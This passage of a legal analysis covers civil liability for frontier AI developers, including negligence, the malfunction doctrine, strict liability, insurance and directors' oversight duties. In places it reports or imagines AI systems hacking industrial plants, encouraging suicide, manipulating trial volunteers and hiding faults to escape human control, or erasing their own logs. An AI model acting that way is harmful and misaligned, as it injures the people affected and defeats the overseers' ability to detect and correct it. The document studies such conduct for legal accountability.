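Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), the accident itself can be enough evidence for a negligence claim to reach the jury. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. The man could not say what anyone had done wrong, but his claim succeeded because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless.

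One version of the doctrine applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement would do little to separate careful AI developers from careless ones. He prefers section 17 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which the test is whether such accidents ordinarily happen because of negligence by the class of people to which the defendant belongs. Judges would still need to know which kinds of model behaviour ordinarily indicate negligence.

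### The malfunction doctrine

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, described earlier, a claimant who proved that a model had behaved like a human criminal, or had clearly fallen short of expected safety, could get her case to the jury even without an expert witness. The jury could find for her but would not have to.

Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably been careful. The difference matters when the evidence is balanced or missing. A jury that thought Cedar was 40% likely to have been careless should find for it under either version. If the jury could not decide whether Cedar had been careless, Cedar would win under the weaker version and lose under the stronger one.

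The doctrine would not cover every harmful answer. Ramakrishnan contrasts a chatbot that encourages a delusional user to kill himself with one that discusses suicide with a lawyer who says, truthfully, that he is researching AI liability. If the lawyer later uses that information to end his life, the answer may still have been reasonable when the model gave it. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information has malfunctioned, but a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong may not be a malfunction.

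The main argument for the inference is that shocking behaviour suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. The doctrine would also help claimants who cannot find an independent expert, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

How strong the inference is depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction too. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and a careless developer's model is 20 times as likely as a careful one's to malfunction in a certain way. If a model does so, the probability that its developer was careless is

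(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 69%

If a careless developer's model is only three times as likely to malfunction, the probability falls to 25%, no matter how shocking the behaviour is. If a model holds a billion conversations a month, and careful development still leaves one dangerous failure in every 100 million, ten failures a month will happen without any negligence.

Nobody has good figures for these rates, which is a reason to prefer the weaker version for now. It lets the claimant reach a jury, and the developer can respond with evidence that the failure was rare and that competent testing would have missed it.

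Another objection is that claimants who do not have to prove carelessness may stop looking for it, so fewer internal documents will become public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make injured people pay for investigations that mainly benefit others. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering.

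### What *Garcia* and *Raine* have decided

Neither of the best-known chatbot cases has tested the malfunction doctrine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let most of the claims survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers whether the law would then allow a remedy. The case settled before anyone decided whether the chatbot was defective, whether the company had been careless, or whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

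Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot was a product, while an early 2026 article for defence lawyers on Mondaq describes that question as open. Other reports of the ruling are closer to the first reading, but the ruling does not bind other courts on either reading.

The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. The state court in San Francisco had not resolved duty, defect or causation when the Mondaq article appeared. A chatbot encouraging suicide is one of Ramakrishnan's central examples of a malfunction, and under his doctrine the parents could get the question of carelessness to a jury without proving that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, and OpenAI says that their son already had a mental illness.

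### California's AB 316

According to Ramakrishnan, California's AB 316, a 2025 law, stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. It does not change the burden of proof. Cedar therefore could not escape a claim by saying that the agent, not the company, chose to attack the plant. It could still argue that it had tested the agent carefully, because that concerns Cedar's own conduct.

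The law may change little in practice. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers answered claims over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying they had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

### The Senate proposal

*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that day that the principle should be "if you break it, you pay for it". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* shows that he proposed to hold companies liable for designing agents recklessly, which is narrower than the strict liability his phrase suggests.

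By the next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It is called the AI Agent Accountability Act and builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes different standards for the two groups:

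- A company or person operating an agent would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against this.

Despite Hawley's talk of recklessness, the developer's standard is close to ordinary negligence. Because frontier developers publish tests of their models' hacking skills, most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Cedar would probably be liable because its engineer had reported the break-ins and Cedar could have blocked the agent's access to outside control systems.

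The bill could do more for victims who lose only money. The existing hacking law lets some victims recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems, which negligence law often does not. But the hacking law excludes civil claims for negligent software design, so the bill would have to change that rule to help these victims sue developers.

The criminal part is harder to defend. Murphy said the heads of AI companies could face prison. Serious crimes usually require proof that the defendant was aware of the danger, but if "had reason to know" were enough for a conviction, an executive could go to prison for missing it.

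Another proposal in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under rules that include strict liability. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported on 7 October that a House Democrat had released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

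### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability removes the question of care altogether. A court could impose it on frontier developers without new legislation if it found that their work was abnormally dangerous. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors, which the judge weighs together:

| Factor | Application to frontier development |
|---|---|
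| High risk of some harm | Disputed; agents have already broken into companies' systems, but nobody knows the probability of mass injury |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | Favours strict liability for models that could help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Favours strict liability, since developers themselves say that tests and safeguards are unreliable |
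| The activity is not in common usage | Disputed; few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them |
| The activity is inappropriate to its location | Little help to either side, because a model can cause harm far from where its developer trained it |
| The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community | Favours developers, unless the court considers only a model's most dangerous abilities |

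The *Restatement (Third)* is simpler and stricter on one point. It requires a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it excludes any activity in common usage. Developers could cite a comment that treats electricity transmission as common because the wires reach most homes, even though a single company may run them. A claimant could answer that people use electricity in much the same form everywhere, while only a few models have ever had the abilities that make frontier development dangerous.

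Ramakrishnan expects the claimant's answer to weaken as more companies become able to build such models. This is a defect in the test as well as an obstacle for the claimant. The public would be in more danger if 50 companies could each release a model that helps terrorists than if two could, but the claimant's answer would be weaker because the activity would be more common.

The doctrine also fits some causes of harm better than others. American courts have usually refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things that other people misuse. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity and did not treat selling a handgun as abnormally dangerous. If a customer used a chatbot to plan an attack, the chatbot's developer would cite that decision.

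Thieves attacked one plant with a stolen model, and that plant's neighbours could cite *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). In that case, thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken. Alaska's Supreme Court still held those who stored the explosives strictly liable. The analogy is imperfect because the explosion happened at the store, whereas the model's thieves caused harm elsewhere. Cedar's neighbours have a simpler argument because no criminal helped the agent attack their plant.

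A court might apply strict liability only to a model's dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could draw that line. If the ability to attack a power grid without human help is abnormally dangerous, they would have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in complex code is too, and then the ability to find flaws in simple code. He thinks the real difference between these abilities is how much risk they create, which negligence law already considers.

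### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can avoid much of this uncertainty by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a bill for states to adopt in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. It defines this as any of the following:

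- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models capable of such harm, and developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It exempts universities, ordinary users and independent companies that build services on someone else's model. A frontier developer could not use a contract to make these companies reimburse it for what it had to pay. Like AB 316, the bill rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously.

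For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of them. The main liability clause does not depend on release, so it appears to cover a stolen model too.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover their full damages from any of them. Suppose one developer trained the original model, another added hacking skills, and the modified model caused $10 billion of damage. Even if the first developer's share was 20%, it could have to pay the $10 billion and then try to recover $8 billion from the second. If the second had gone bankrupt, the first would bear that loss.

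Three hundred injuries would not meet the bill's threshold, so the neighbours of either chemical plant would probably have to prove negligence, unless the attack also disrupted critical infrastructure. But the bill lets claimants combine the harm one developer's models cause over 12 months. If Cedar's models seriously injured 200 other people in that period, the neighbours in Cedar's case would no longer have to prove negligence, so their rights could depend on accidents they knew nothing about.

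Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies. Pre-trial discovery reduces this problem, but lawyers must still find and understand the evidence. The bill would also leave victims to prove causation.

Ramakrishnan adds that proving carelessness often makes it easier to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it increased the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happened, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Claimants might therefore keep trying to prove carelessness even if they no longer had to.

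### How much of an activity is too much

Ramakrishnan sets out and then criticises another argument for strict liability, whose leading proponents include the legal economist Steven Shavell. Negligence law makes people take care but usually ignores how often they do something, as in Weil's example of the SUV driver. A driver who had to pay for every accident would consider whether a long scenic route was worth the extra risk to pedestrians.

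Suppose a developer plans to release three AI agents. It takes every reasonable precaution, but each agent still creates an expected harm of $30 million.

| Agent | Profit before liability | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $100 million | $70 million |
| Second | $50 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| Third | $20 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

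Under negligence, the developer releases all three agents, because careful developers do not pay for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it does not release the third. This is the right decision if profits reflect the full benefit to everyone, because the third agent does $30 million of harm and produces $20 million of benefit.

Weil makes a similar argument for frontier AI, which he compares to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He thinks strict liability would slow development only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow. Strict liability would also avoid the problem that courts may not examine the decision to release a model at all, though Ramakrishnan denies that negligence law has this gap. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that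 is too harmful for anyone to use.

### Benefits the developer does not receive

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. If the third agent also saved hospitals $25 million, none of which went to the developer, its total benefit would be $45 million. That would outweigh the $30 million of harm, but the developer still would not release it under strict liability.

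The same incentive applies to individual answers. Suppose many people ask a model what dose of a common medicine is safe, and a few use the answer to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such injury might make the model refuse to answer, although most people would be safer with the information. A general rule of strict liability would even make a developer pay if someone learned to code from its model and later used the skill to steal cryptocurrency.

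Shavell and Weil would address this problem with subsidies. If the government paid the developer $25 million for the third agent's benefit to hospitals, releasing the agent would earn the developer $15 million after liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could identify such benefits across a frontier model's many uses. A general grant would not solve the problem either, because the developer would receive it whether or not its model answered questions about medicine.

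These examples count less against the Future of Life Institute's bill, because medical answers and coding lessons rarely lead to 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The objection is still serious when the same ability makes a model both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems and help a criminal attack them. If its developer released it carefully and it prevented ten disasters for every one it caused, strict liability would still make the developer pay for the disasters the model caused, with no credit for those it prevented.

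### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Strict liability can also lead to less care when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a firm has $500 billion and its model could cause $5 trillion of harm. An $80 million precaution would reduce the probability of this from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would reduce the expected harm to the public by

1/10,000 × $5 trillion = $500 million

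Reasonable care clearly requires the precaution. But the firm can lose only the $500 billion it has, so it compares its own expected payments:

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Worth $80 million to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Negligence | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, the precaution halves the firm's chance of losing everything. Under negligence, it also protects the firm from liability if the disaster still happens, because the firm took reasonable care. That added protection makes the precaution worthwhile for the firm.

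Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a firm with less than $1 trillion no reason to prefer a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage over a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion, since having to pay for either would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the firm might avoid liability by choosing the less dangerous option. He adds that a company's lawyers can use the prospect of avoiding liability to argue for more precautions, whereas under strict liability they could not promise executives that precautions would protect the company in this way.

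Negligence has the advantage only for firms with between $400 billion and $800 billion at stake. With the same probabilities and the same precaution, the precaution becomes worthwhile above $400 billion under negligence and above $800 billion under strict liability. A firm worth $300 billion would skip it under both rules.

It also depends on accurate courts. Let q be the chance that a court holds the firm liable if it skipped the precaution, and r the chance that it wrongly holds the firm liable if it took it. In millions of dollars, the firm takes the precaution only if

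100q > 80 + 50r

If victims could prove carelessness only 70% of the time, the firm would expect to pay $70 million if it skipped the precaution, so it would not spend $80 million on it. The malfunction doctrine could help by making carelessness easier to prove. But hindsight might lead juries to find careful firms negligent too. If they did so half the time, taking the precaution would cost the firm $105 million on average, more than the $100 million it would expect to pay for skipping it if courts always caught careless firms.

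The Future of Life Institute's bill preserves negligence claims, but this would not restore the reward for taking care, because a careful firm would defeat the negligence claim and still lose all its assets under strict liability.

The insolvency argument is much weaker for disasters that a developer could pay for. If the harm in the example were $400 billion, strict liability would make the firm pay for all of it, so reducing the risk would save the firm as much as it saved the public. The bill covers many losses of this kind because its threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

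### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter disasters larger than a developer's assets and insurance. He proposes making developers pay extra when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and has trouble finding volunteers. It manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted it to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might have hidden it until it could escape human control. Weil would therefore award punitive damages for the risk of that larger disaster, on top of compensation for the participants.

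The calculation depends on how many near misses there are for each disaster. In the insolvency example, the firm could not pay $4.5 trillion of the $5 trillion loss. If there were 1,000 near misses for each disaster, courts could cover the gap by adding $4.5 billion to the damages for each near miss. If there were only ten, they would have to add $450 billion each time, and the second award would bankrupt the firm.

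Near misses may be fairly common for agents that hack. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint says that after the attack on Hugging Face, developers were reportedly investigating thousands of possible cases in which models had acted without human control. That figure comes from claimants who want to stop frontier development, and the cases may vary greatly in seriousness. For biological weapons, however, the first successful misuse might be the catastrophe itself. Weil concedes that if near misses are unlikely, regulators may need to approve models before release.

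The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the clinical trial's victims received $50 million in compensation, that guideline would limit punitive damages to about $450 million, a tenth of the $4.5 billion needed. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. An award based on risks to millions of strangers would be open to the same objection.

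Even without those limits, a court would have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that never happened. Experts who disagreed about the chance of disaster before release might disagree just as much about how close a near miss had come to being one.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make developers take account of losses they cannot pay themselves. Suppose the law required the firm with $500 billion to insure a further $400 billion of liability. If the insurer checked for the $80 million precaution and priced its policy accordingly, the precaution would reduce the premium by about $40 million. It would also reduce the firm's own expected loss by $50 million, so the firm would gain by taking it even under strict liability.

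An insurer would need to know how much a precaution reduced the risk. Weil says that regulators would also have to estimate the most harm each system was likely to cause before they could set the amount of cover. Both tasks require better tests than now exist. Without them, an insurer might charge careful and careless developers the same premium. The insurance would then pay victims but give developers no reason to improve.

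Insurers may also refuse to cover so much. Anthropic warned investors about the insurance industry's capacity in its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, as cited in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint. That warning is a company's account of its own risks, not an insurer's assessment. If the warning is right, a law requiring full cover would in practice forbid frontier development.

A smaller requirement would be easier to meet but would deter less. If the firm had to insure only $10 billion, the precaution would reduce its premium by about $1 million.

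The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with similar losses from nuclear power by combining insurance with a cap on liability. The operator of each American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more. No accident has required the shared contributions.

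A shared fund gives each company a reason to watch its competitors, because it will have to help pay for their accidents. But capping contributions can reduce both prevention and compensation. If five frontier developers each had to contribute at most $20 billion after a disaster, the $80 million precaution would reduce their combined expected payments by only $10 million. Victims of the $5 trillion disaster would receive $100 billion from the fund, even though the developer that harmed them had $500 billion.

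Weil thinks a cap like this makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, and he rejects it for frontier AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes. Nuclear operators also need licences and must follow detailed safety rules, so the United States does not depend on the threat of lawsuits to keep reactors safe.

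## How closely courts should examine a developer's own safety judgement

Under negligence and most other liability rules, though not under strict liability, a court must decide whether a developer's safety decision was good. It can examine the decision closely or mostly defer to the developer.

### Conduct and review

Melvin Eisenberg, an American professor of corporate law, distinguished standards of conduct from standards of review in *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (1993). A standard of conduct describes how a person should act, and a standard of review is the test a court applies to decide whether that person is liable. In *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (2004), he writes that the two match for drivers, who should drive carefully and are liable if a court finds they did not. Company directors should make reasonable decisions, but courts often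 hold them liable only for irrational ones. That test is much easier for directors to meet, since people often call each other's conduct unreasonable but, as Eisenberg notes, very seldom call it irrational.

Suppose a frontier developer's directors are considering the $40 million delay discussed earlier, which pays for itself if it reduces the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by at least 4 in 100,000. The safety team expects a reduction of 10 in 100,000 and recommends the delay, but the chief scientist expects a reduction of only 1 in 100,000. The directors read both reports, accept the chief scientist's estimate and release the model on schedule, and a catastrophe follows.

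A court that examined whether the decision to release was reasonable could find that the safety team had much better evidence and that the release was careless. Given the same duty and evidence, a court that required only a rational decision would probably accept the decision, because the directors relied on a qualified person's estimate.

*The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on whether the two standards differ. In *The role of aspiration in corporate fiduciary duties*, Velasco accepts that they differ but worries that people who care only about liability will stop taking the demanding standard seriously. A developer's safety team could face the same problem. If courts accepted any coherent reason for a release, the team could not tell executives that the company would probably lose a lawsuit if it skipped a worthwhile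 precaution.

### The business judgment rule

American courts apply the lenient test, called the business judgment rule, when shareholders complain that a decision harmed their company. As Eisenberg sets it out, the rule protects directors on four conditions:

- they made a decision, as opposed to simply failing to act;
- they informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate;
- they acted in good faith;
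- they had no financial interest in the matter.

If directors meet these conditions, they are liable only if the decision was irrational, and few decisions are. In *Selheimer v. Manganese Corp. of America* (1966), a Pennsylvania court held managers liable for spending heavily on a plant that they knew could not make a profit, partly because it had no railway siding.

Minutes and reports therefore matter a great deal under this rule, because they help to prove that the directors informed themselves. In *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor* (1993), most of the directors knew little or nothing about the sale of their company until they arrived at the meeting where they approved it. Delaware's Supreme Court withdrew the rule's protection and made them prove that the price of $23 a share was fair. They eventually did, so their poor process exposed the decision to closer examination but did not make them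 liable.

The rule protects judgements, so it does not cover a precaution that nobody considered. The directors of the developer whose weights were stolen could claim to have made a judgement if they had studied the data cap and rejected it, but not if no one had ever raised it, however many other precautions the minutes recorded.

Eisenberg gives three main reasons for this leniency. Courts tend to mistake an unlucky decision for a bad one. Outside directors, who in 2004 typically earned $40,000 to $50,000 a year, could owe millions for one mistake. Shareholders also often benefit from risk. He compares two investments of $1 million. One has a 75% chance of gaining $2 million but otherwise loses everything. The other has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise returns the money. The riskier investment gains $1.25 million on average and the safer one $900,000. Shareholders can spread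 their money across many companies, so they should want directors to take the risk.

That last reason depends on who bears the loss. Suppose that failure of the riskier investment would also do $4 million of damage to people living nearby. Its value to everyone together would be

$1.25 million − (25% × $4 million) = $250,000

The safer investment would then be better overall, but the shareholders would still prefer the riskier one if they did not have to pay for the damage.

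Courts generally do not let companies use the business judgment rule against injured outsiders. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a Los Angeles housing complex ordered a resident to remove outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. An intruder attacked her after she turned them off. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the association and its directors for negligence, and held that the rule did not protect the directors from her claim. The neighbours of a chemical plant could likewise argue that the rule does not protect a frontier developer from their claims.

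### Oversight of safety: Blue Bell and Boeing

Directors can also harm a company by failing to oversee its managers. The *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, and then to monitor it. Shareholders must prove more than carelessness. They must show that the directors made no such effort or consciously ignored what the system reported. Delaware judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

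The claim became somewhat easier to bring in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after listeria contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to Mondaq, the complaint alleged that inspections before the outbreak had found increasingly serious problems, but that there was no record of the board ever discussing them. The board had no food safety committee, no process that required managers to keep it informed and no schedule for discussing food safety. Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not show that the directors were monitoring safety. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The law firm Jones Day predicted in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) that shareholders'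 lawyers would use the decision after other serious safety failures.

They soon used it against Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. Software had pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2013, engineers had proposed a feature that would detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of its cost and the extra pilot training.

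In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue the directors. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had to assume at that stage that their specific allegations were true. Those allegations, and the board records the parties submitted, described large gaps:

- No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. From the start of the 737 MAX's development until its grounding, the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with it.
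- The board had no schedule for discussing aircraft safety, and its first call after the first crash was optional.
- Managers did not have to send the directors safety reports. After the first crash, the chief executive wrote when he chose to and assured them that the aircraft was safe.
- Employees' warnings went to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no means of reporting to the directors.

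Boeing had written a safety assessment for the federal aviation regulator, run its own analyses and obtained the regulator's approval. Zurn held that routine regulatory compliance did not show that the board was overseeing safety.

Gaps in the records counted as evidence. *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, highlights Zurn's view that a judge may infer that helpful information does not exist if it is missing from the documents a company hands over. The directors' emails also hurt them. Days after the second crash, one director proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality, which Zurn treated as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

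This kind of claim still sets a low standard for the safety work itself. Zurn wrote that directors must "try" to set up a reasonable system and that they have wide discretion over its design. The shareholders would have had a much weaker case if Boeing's directors had created a safety committee that met every quarter and believed whatever managers said, but such a committee would not have made the aircraft any safer.

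The claim also belongs to the company. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but the suit concerned the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors lost. The board later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra. Because the shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, the settlement did not compensate the families, who had to bring their own claims.

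### Oversight claims against AI companies

Little law yet applies these doctrines to AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about the oversight of AI risk. Even outside AI, *Caremark* claims almost never reach trial. An $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. A post listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 describes it as perhaps the first such case against a public company's director to reach trial.

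Most of the recent commentary concerns companies that use AI, not those that build it. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) examines boards that rely on AI systems to detect fraud or security problems. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) discusses what directors must do when their company adopts an AI tool.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* is more directly relevant to frontier developers' decisions. It discusses AI systems that, with limited human review, change their own code or training to make later versions better at improving themselves. The post argues that keeping such systems safe and controllable could be as central to a company that depends on them as food safety was to Blue Bell, though it acknowledges that no court has yet said so.

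A major obstacle is a Delaware decision about SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers used in 2020 to enter its customers' networks. The judge dismissed the shareholders' oversight claim because they had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Delaware courts are also reluctant to punish directors for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk rather than a breach of the law. The Stanford post therefore stresses California's SB 53, which makes some AI safety work a legal obligation. According to the post, the strongest claim would probably arise if advisers told directors that a design choice would make a system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without adequate controls.

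Company officers can also owe the duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. Under a 2023 court decision involving McDonald's, a chief AI officer who learned that a system was erasing its own logs might have to tell the board.

OpenAI's shareholders would have trouble arguing that its directors had no oversight system at all, because the company set up a board committee for safety and security in 2024. In a suit over the attack on Hugging Face, they would probably have to prove that directors knew of the warnings in May and June 2026 and consciously ignored them. Showing that responders had misjudged the alerts would not be enough.

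Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects, but Delaware's statute gives those people no right to enforce that balance. The statute also protects a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. This protection is close to the business judgment rule.

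### Government agencies and uncertain science

A developer could point out that courts defer to expert bodies on difficult scientific questions. The leading example is *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste, once in permanent storage, would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody could be sure of that. An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent.

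Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* quotes the Supreme Court's view that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to consider the relevant factors and explain how the facts supported its choice. It had disclosed the scientific uncertainty, and its other estimates were cautious.

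Predictions about frontier models are at least as uncertain, but a developer differs from the Commission. Congress gave the Commission the job of deciding, it had to hear public objections, and it did not earn money from each plant it licensed. A developer that wants similar deference on the science should at least have to give similar reasons, including a frank account of what it does not know.

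Courts have been inconsistent about deference. *Judicial Review in Public and Private Governance* (Stein, 2024) describes recent decisions that gave less deference to agencies, universities and company boards, and finds the results unpredictable. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court again told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews.

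### A jury owes the developer no deference

In a negligence case, jurors can consider a developer's reasons but do not have to defer to them. On appeal, judges defer to the jury and usually let its verdict stand if reasonable jurors could have reached it.

The standard of review matters most when the quality of the process and the quality of the decision differ. Imagine that one developer's directors study every report for two days and then approve a release that no reasonable developer would have approved. Another developer's directors approve a release after five minutes without reading anything, but the decision happens to be reasonable.

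| Type of review | Careful process, unreasonable release | Careless process, reasonable release |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Directors win unless the decision was irrational | Directors lose the rule's protection but can still defend the decision itself |
| *Caremark* duty | Directors win unless they acted in bad faith | Directors win unless they had made no real effort to oversee safety |
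| Review of an agency, if one had made the decision | Decision probably stands if the agency explained it rationally | Agency must reconsider and give reasons |
| Negligence jury | Developer has breached its duty | Developer has not breached its duty |

The jury's approach suits injured outsiders better because their injuries depend on what the developer did, not on how long its directors discussed it.

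### Four premises for closer review

One argument is that courts should closely review decisions about catastrophic risk because the harm is irreversible, the people exposed did not consent, and the developer profits from going ahead. Juries already owe developers no deference, so this argument matters mainly when someone proposes giving them deference, for example through a professional standard of care or a safe harbour.

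A mistaken release can do far more harm than a mistaken delay, because compensation cannot bring back the dead. But death is just as permanent in a car crash, and courts judge drivers by ordinary negligence. The Hand formula for negligence already includes the size of the loss, so judging a developer more harshly because the deaths are permanent could count those deaths twice.

Permanent harm may also make hindsight bias worse. Eisenberg cites an experiment in which 112 anaesthesiologists judged identical care more harshly when the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. The possibility of permanent harm is therefore a stronger reason to check a dangerous decision carefully before anyone acts on it than to judge it more harshly afterwards, when the scale of the disaster is most likely to distort the court's view.

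One of the main justifications for the business judgment rule is that shareholders consent to the risk. They choose to invest, can sell their shares and receive part of the profit. The plant's neighbours had no such choice and receive none of the profit, which is a strong reason to deny developers the same protection.

Delaying a model can also harm people, which is a reason for courts not to favour caution in every case. Patients who would have benefited from the model did not consent to the delay and will probably never know what they lost. Eisenberg observes that nobody sues directors for taking too little risk. Courts therefore hardly ever see people harmed by excessive delays, although they do see people harmed by reckless releases.

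The business judgment rule does not protect directors who have a financial interest in a decision. A developer has a similar conflict when it chooses between its own revenue and strangers' safety. The comparison is not exact, because the rule is concerned with directors' personal gains, not the ordinary profits that shareholders want them to pursue. But the company's profit still creates a conflict of interest when its decision puts outsiders at risk.

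Judges and jurors often lack the expertise to second-guess engineers, and the developer often knows its model best. These are the usual objections to close review, but outsiders can still see some mistakes. Boeing's analysts found that a failure of the 737 MAX's software could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and then assumed that pilots would respond within four. A judge can ask for evidence that pilots respond that quickly without knowing how to design flight software.

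Some disputes will be too technical for a judge to assess without help. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. A court can also consider who made each judgement and what that person stood to gain. Other things being equal, a safety team that recommended an expensive delay deserves more credence than a manager whose bonus depended on the launch date.

**Errors that nobody can correct**

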